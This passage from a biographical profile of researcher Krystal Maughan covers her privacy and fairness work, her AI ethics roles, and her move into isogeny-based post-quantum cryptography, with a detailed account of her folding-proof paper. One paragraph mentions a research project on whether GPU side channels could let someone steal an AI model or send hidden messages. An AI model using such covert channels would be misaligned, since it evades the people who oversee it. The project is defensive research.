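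Maughan said that records without names can still be matched with an outside source, giving the example of taxi records that researchers had once linked to paparazzi photographs of celebrities. A photograph of someone getting into a cab can reveal the place and time of the pickup. If only one trip in the records fits, anyone can look up where the passenger went and how much they tipped. The company that released the records can't prevent this by checking its own files, because the photographs belong to someone else. Differential privacy, which she was studying at the time, is meant to protect against this kind of matching.

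She was also hopeful about AI. She mentioned an acquaintance at UCLA who was using it to predict when an elderly person is about to fall, and said she liked applications that people help to shape. In a CV from that winter, Maughan (2021) lists similar work of her own: research on "participatory fairness" with Near and Swati Gupta, and a talk on designing a data survey together with the people it covers.

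### Ethics, art and AI safety

In July 2020 the new Springer journal *AI and Ethics* invited Maughan to join its board. She lists herself as a board member for 2020 and as a reviewer from then on. That summer she moderated a panel on AI ethics at a conference run by the news site VentureBeat, and in the autumn she gave a short keynote on fairness in data at an MIT event about racism in health care. For younger audiences, Career Girls has 28 short videos with her, including ones on bias, data privacy and the importance of empathy in data science.

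She returned to her film and art background in the same year. She was one of 18 people in a workshop on surveillance and ethics at the School for Poetic Computation, taught by an artist who goes by American Artist. In December she presented "Archipelago Pensée", a poster of her own artwork and writing, at the first Resistance AI workshop at NeurIPS.

Maughan seems to have made no public statement on catastrophic risk from AI, or for or against any particular AI regulation. Her remarks on privacy in the podcast come closest to the second topic. She has, however, joined AI safety projects. SatisfIA, led by Jobst Heitzig, lists her as a team member for deep learning and information theory, and according to her CV, she began working with him in 2024.

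The SatisfIA team designs AI agents that do not try to maximize anything. Maximizing is dangerous if the target leaves out something people care about, because the agent will sacrifice whatever is missing to raise its score. The team would give an agent a range to stay within, such as global warming of zero to two degrees with no fall in economic output. Many plans meet a goal like that, so the agent can choose one of the safer ones. The project's website gives a possible existential threat from powerful AI as its motivation, though its roughly 15 volunteers may not all hold that view.

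SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research, also lists Maughan on a project on side channels in graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. A side channel is an unintended leak of information, for example through timing or power use. The project is about whether someone could use such leaks to steal a model or send hidden messages, a topic closer to her training in security.

### The 2025 pause

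In *BAI's NeurIPS Workshop and Travel Grant Program* (2025), Black in AI's president, Sanmi Koyejo, and chief executive, Gelyn Watkins, announced that there would be no workshop at NeurIPS and no travel grants that year. The two programs had brought Maughan and many others together. Koyejo and Watkins wrote that over eight years the organization had spent more than $2 million so that more than 600 researchers from over 40 countries could attend, or roughly $3,300 each. The organization's "about" page gives the same sum but only "some 400+" recipients, and may be older.

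Koyejo and Watkins said they wanted to study the programs' long-term effects and find "scalable and sustainable" forms of support. They mentioned their supporters' changing priorities but did not report a shortage of money. They also listed results that did not depend on the conference: more than 20 leading computer science programs had dropped the GRE after the group's advocacy, and the group had secured over 700 application fee waivers and supported more than 900 students through its graduate preparation program. These are the organization's own counts, and some of those universities might have dropped the test anyway.

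The group had announced a new board of directors and new advisers four days before the pause. Black in AI's *Articles* shows no announcement since the pause that the workshop or the grants have returned, although the grant program's page still describes them in the present tense. The next news item, from May 2026, welcomes Odest Chadwicke Jenkins as a new director. Jenkins is the professor whose warning about isolation Maughan had repeated in 2020.

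## The move to post-quantum cryptography, from 2021

Maughan began to move into post-quantum cryptography while she was still working on the fairness papers. She dates her interest to the winter of 2020. In spring 2021 she took a course on the subject from Christelle Vincent, a number theorist at Vermont, who became her second adviser that year alongside Near.

### A second adviser and a second education

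In mid-September 2021, Maughan still listed "Trustworthy AI" as a research interest alongside isogeny cryptography, her chosen branch of post-quantum cryptography. Less than three weeks later, Maughan (2021) listed only cryptography. By March 2022, Maughan (2022) had put Vincent ahead of Near among her supervisors and added a minor in pure mathematics. In July 2022, however, she added algorithmic fairness back to the list. She was spending that summer in AI research at JPMorgan, and the last papers on prediction sensitivity date from the same year, so her move to cryptography was more gradual than the autumn résumés suggest.

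She had a lot of mathematics to learn. In autumn 2021 she took two graduate algebra courses at once, one of them Vincent's. In 2022 she studied elliptic curves with Vincent and sat in on her number theory course. Two of her three oral exams for the doctorate were in mathematics, on elliptic curves and graph theory. The third covered quantum computing and codebreaking.

Maughan says she moved because she preferred pure mathematics and its overlap with quantum computing, although papers take longer there and she thought generative AI would have paid much better. She also felt that mathematicians and quantum researchers had invested in her. In AI she had met what she calls "researcher tokenism", where people want someone like her for a panel or a brochure but do not treat all researchers as equals. She also objected to conferences that ask first-time authors to review papers with little mentoring.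 In April 2023 she presented a poster at a workshop of Eurocrypt, a major cryptography conference, in Lyon. She wrote in *Friday April 28th* (Maughan, 2023) that she came away "certain I was an isogenist".

Her internships moved to cryptography later than her research did. At Microsoft in 2021 she co-wrote an internal paper on combining data from users' devices, and she had a separate contract for open-source work on reinforcement learning. At JPMorgan in 2022 she was one of ten summer associates in quantitative AI research, and she gave the bank's cryptography group an hour-long talk on isogenies. She first interned on a cryptography team in 2024, at Visa Research.

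From January 22 to February 16, 2024, Maughan was a visiting student at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley, with funding for a program on quantum algorithms and error correction. In *Saturday February 17th*, Maughan (2024) wrote that people there cared more about her interests than about where she studied. Part of the work for her main cryptography paper took place during a visit to that program.

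### Elliptic curves and isogenies

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation of the form y² = x³ + Ax + B, plus one extra point that acts as zero. To add two points, you draw a line through them, find where it meets the curve again, and reflect that point across the x-axis. Cryptographers use whole numbers modulo a large prime p, or pairs of them, instead of ordinary numbers.

Cryptographers have used elliptic curves since the mid-1980s (Arpin and Martindale, 2026, *Exploiting Higher Dimensions in Isogeny-Based Cryptography*). The older elliptic-curve systems rely on the discrete logarithm problem, which is to find k given a point P and the result of adding P to itself k times. A large quantum computer could solve this problem quickly.

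Isogeny cryptography instead uses maps between curves. These maps, called isogenies, preserve addition, so adding two points and then mapping the sum gives the same result as mapping both points and then adding. The simplest kind, a 2-isogeny, sends exactly one point other than zero to zero. That point has y = 0, so its x-coordinate is a root of the cubic x³ + Ax + B. The cubic has three roots, so each curve has three 2-isogenies out of it.

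A formula that Jacques Vélu published in 1971 gives the next curve from a root r. With t = 3r² + A, the new coefficients are A − 5t and B − 7rt. The curve y² = x³ − x has roots 0, 1 and −1. Choosing r = 1 gives t = 2, so the next curve is y² = x³ − 11x − 14.

Linking all the curves in this way produces a graph. Cryptographers usually use the graph of supersingular curves, a special class with about p/12 members. *Supersingular isogeny graphs and orientations* (Stange, 2023) describes the hard problem behind the cryptography as finding a path between two given curves. Each step of a walk is easy to compute, since it needs only a root and a formula. But for a 256-bit prime the graph has about 10⁷⁶ curves, and there is no known fast way to recover a long walk from its two ends alone, even with a quantum computer.

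### What the 2022 attack broke

Maughan had been in the field for over a year when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke its best-known scheme, Supersingular Isogeny Diffie–Hellman (SIDH). In SIDH, two people who wanted a shared key each took a secret walk and published the curve where it ended. Each also had to publish where their secret isogeny sent certain points, because the other person needed the resulting points to compute the key. Castryck and Decru showed how to recover the secret from that extra information.

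The Castryck-Decru attack on SIDH needed only an ordinary computer. SIKE, a version of SIDH, had reached a late stage of NIST's competition for post-quantum standards. In NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath*, the original attack takes 62 minutes to break a setting called SIKEp434, and the company's faster version takes 10. Even the largest setting took only one to two hours to break.

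The attack does not help someone who knows only the two end curves, so it did not solve the general problem of finding a path between them. Bobrysheva, Zelenetsky and Davydov (2026), in *Survey of isogeny-based signature schemes resistant to Castryck–Decru attack*, report that many schemes resist it and that their small keys keep researchers interested. One isogeny scheme, SQIsign, is among the candidates in NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (May 2026).

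The general problem has since become easier, at least in theory. The best earlier method took about p^(1/2) operations. Wesolowski (2026), in *The supersingular isogeny problem in time and memory p^(1/3+o(1))*, reduced this to about p^(1/3) under a plausible assumption. Udovenko (2026), in *Solving the supersingular isogeny problem in time p^(2/5+o(1))*, gives a slower method that needs no such assumption. For a 256-bit prime p, the three methods take roughly 2¹²⁸, 2⁸⁵ and 2¹⁰² operations. These figures ignore large overheads, and both new methods need about as much memory as time, so they are far less practical than the figures suggest. Mamah (2026), in *Concrete Security Assessment of Isogeny-based Cryptography with the new Isogeny-Path algorithm*, examines what resources Wesolowski's attack would need in practice.

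### A starting curve that nobody understands

Some isogeny schemes also require that a curve's endomorphism ring, which is made up of the isogenies from the curve to itself, be hard to compute. In *Unconditional foundations for supersingular isogeny-based cryptography*, Herlédan Le Merdy and Wesolowski (2025) proved that computing these rings is essentially as hard as finding isogenies. Anyone who knows the rings of two curves can efficiently find an isogeny between them.

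The first isogeny scheme was a hash function by Denis Charles, Eyal Goren and Kristin Lauter. A hash function condenses a message into a short fingerprint, and nobody should be able to find two messages with the same fingerprint. In this scheme, the bits of the message determine the turns of a walk from curve to curve, and the final curve is the fingerprint. But a person who knows the endomorphism ring of the starting curve can construct two walks that end at the same curve, which gives two messages with the same fingerprint. Several later schemes also need a starting curve whose endomorphism ring is unknown.

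Such a curve is hard to make. The standard methods produce curves whose rings are known or easy to compute. A random walk from one of these curves leads to a new one, but whoever takes the walk can use the path to compute the new curve's ring. Vincent and 14 co-authors had explored ways around this problem in *Failing to Hash Into Supersingular Isogeny Graphs*. Jao and Mamah (2026), in *On the Spectral theory of Isogeny Graphs and Quantum Sampling*, study how a quantum computer could produce curves whose rings are hard to compute.

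Without a quantum computer, several people can share the job. The first takes a secret walk from a public curve and passes on only the endpoint, the second walks on from there, and so on. Nobody knows the whole path unless they all pool their secrets. However, the last person could discard the curve they received, walk from one with a known ring, and submit the endpoint of that walk instead. Each participant must therefore give a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they know a walk from the previous curve to the new one but reveals nothing else about it.

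Andrea Basso and colleagues published such a ceremony in 2023. Mokrani and Jao describe it as secure if at least one participant is honest. Each participant must check everyone else's proof, so the work grows with the group. Someone who joins after 100 walks has 100 proofs to check.

### Folding many proofs into one

In their 2024 paper *Foldable, Recursive Proofs of Isogeny Computation with Reduced Time Complexity*, Maughan, Near and Vincent set out to replace that stack of proofs with a single one. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work.

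Each participant first chooses a string of random bits, one for each step. At each curve, one of the three roots leads back to the previous curve, and the next bit determines which of the other two to use. In simplified coordinates, the paper's starting curve is y² = x³ − 11x − 14, from the example above. The root −2 leads back to y² = x³ − x, so the bit determines whether to use 1 + 2√2 or 1 − 2√2. Vélu's formula then gives the next curve.

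The participant must then prove that they followed these rules. Maughan and her co-authors wrote the walk in about 200 lines of Python and used PicoZK, a tool from Near's laboratory, to turn it into an arithmetic circuit. Other software rewrote the circuit as a list of constraints, each requiring that one quantity times another equals a third. The secret bits are the hidden input. The curves at both ends and the direction back from the final curve are public. That direction reveals the last step of the walk but not the rest.

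The final tool is Nova, a folding scheme that Abhiram Kothapalli, Srinath Setty and Ioanna Tzialla published in 2022. It merges two lists of constraints into one of the same length. Take a single constraint, a · b = c, and suppose that one walk satisfies it with 2 · 3 = 6 and the next with 4 · 5 = 20. Nova multiplies the second set of values by a random number, say 10, and adds the first, which gives a = 42, b = 53 and c = 206. The product is 2,226, so the constraint no longer holds. Nova therefore uses a looser form with two extra terms:

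a · b = u · c + e

A fresh walk has u = 1 and e = 0. Folding gives u = 1 + 10 = 11. It also produces a correction from the mixed products, 2 · 5 + 4 · 3 − 6 − 20 = −4, which is multiplied by 10 to give e = −40. The equation now balances because 11 · 206 − 40 = 2,226.

If the second walk were false, with 4 · 5 = 21, the correction would be −5 and the equation would fail. A cheat could make it hold by using −15 instead, but would need to know the random number first. Nova prevents this by requiring a commitment to the correction before the random number is set. A commitment hides a value and stops the sender from changing it later, like a sealed envelope.

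A checker tests one list of constraints, no matter how many walks went into it. Each participant must still prove their own walk, so the total proving work grows with the number of participants.

### The results and their limits

Maughan and her co-authors ran the system on a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory:

| Steps in the walk | Constraints | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
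| 50 | 16,401 | 76 s | 3.1 s |
| 100 | 20,601 | 97 s | 3.4 s |
| 200 | 29,201 | 110 s | 4.0 s |

Going from 50 to 200 steps adds 12,800 constraints, or about 85 per step. Another 12,100 or so are needed however long the walk is, probably mostly for Nova's check that the previous fold was correct. Quadrupling the length of the walk raises the proving time by less than half.

The walks also need to be longer. The paper requires each walk to be long enough to end almost anywhere in the graph, but a 256-bit prime gives about 2²⁵² curves, and a 200-step walk can reach at most 2²⁰⁰ of them, a tiny fraction. A 50-step walk is not even secret, because someone who searches from both ends needs to try only about 34 million curves from each. This is easy to fix, since at 85 constraints per step, a 256-step walk would need about 34,000 constraints.

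The paper's main claim is about the number of participants, but its table varies only the length of a walk. Nova's design keeps checking time constant as more people join, but the paper does not measure this. It also does not time an older method on the same laptop, which would show how large a group must be before folding saves time.

The code also works for only one prime, p = 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977, because Nova and the other software support few curves and the team found only one with a suitable prime. This prime, which Bitcoin's signatures also use, suits many isogeny schemes poorly. They often need p + 1 to be divisible by a large power of two, and here the largest is 16. Maughan and colleagues call the restriction purely a matter of implementation, and support for more curves would ease it.

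The paper does not discuss privacy between participants, which is a harder problem. In Nova's basic design, whoever extends the chain needs the hidden values as well as the commitments to them. Nothing has been folded after the first walk, so the second participant would receive the first one's secret bits. Nova can add a zero-knowledge layer to the finished proof, but a ceremony among people who distrust one another needs that protection at every handover.

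The other large weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that Nova is not quantum-safe, because its commitments rely on the discrete logarithm problem. An attacker with a large quantum computer could open a commitment to a different value, choose the correction after seeing the random number, and so produce a valid-looking proof of a walk that never happened. They could then introduce a curve whose endomorphism ring they know and break whatever scheme was built on it, for example by finding two messages with the same hash. They would have to do this during the ceremony. A later forgery could not change a curve that honest participants had already agreed on, although newcomers could no longer rely on the proof alone.

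Two earlier posters on this work had "Post-Quantum Secure" in their titles, according to a CV Maughan wrote in about 2024. The paper's title does not include the phrase.

### Newer proofs and folding schemes

Other researchers have made individual isogeny proofs more efficient. Cong, Lai and Levin had already described walks as circuits for general-purpose proof systems in 2023, and den Hollander, Kleine and colleagues (2024) build on that work with a more efficient equation for each step. The Vermont paper does not cite Cong, Lai and Levin, and its novelty is the folding. Levin and Pedersen, in *Faster Proofs and VRFs from Isogenies*, improve the same approach with different formulas for the steps. These other methods do not merge proofs, so a checker still has to verify one per walk.

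Maughan and her co-authors wrote that they knew of no suitable quantum-safe folding scheme, but that their circuit could switch to one when it appeared. Candidates now include LatticeFold, which Dan Boneh and Binyi Chen released in 2024, and Neo, which Wilson Nguyen and Srinath Setty released in 2025. Both use commitments based on lattice problems, which quantum computers are not known to solve easily. But they are designed for numbers much smaller than a 256-bit prime, so the isogeny circuit would need many more constraints. The Vermont group does not seem to have published a version that uses either scheme.

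### Later work and the end of the doctorate

Maughan's next isogeny paper, *Cycles and Cuts in Supersingular L-Isogeny Graphs*, written with Sarah Arpin, Ross Bowden, James Clements, Wissam Ghantous and Jason LeGrow, appeared in 2025. It studies graphs that allow isogenies of several small degrees. Maughan and her coauthors count closed loops in these graphs. Each loop is an isogeny from a curve to itself, so it reveals part of the curve's endomorphism ring. They also compare ways of cutting the graphs into weakly connected parts.

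She still did some work in machine learning. In 2024, she, Kristin Lauter, Cathy Li, Rachel Newton and Megha Srivastava tested whether machine learning models could learn modular multiplication, an operation that much of cryptography relies on. Both methods they tried had limited success.

In August 2025 she was still a doctoral researcher at Vermont. In *PQC & Math Culture with Krystal A. Maughan*, Hansen and Jayaraj (2025) interviewed her for the podcast Quantum Computing Now during a summer school on quantum simulation. The Org dates her doctorate from autumn 2019 to summer 2026, but the end date may be a planned one. She is not listed in the University of Vermont's *Graduate Student Dissertation and Thesis Defense Notices* for November 2 to December 15, 2026. She may have defended earlier in the year, but as of early December 2026 there seems to be no public record of a defense, a finished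 dissertation or a new post.
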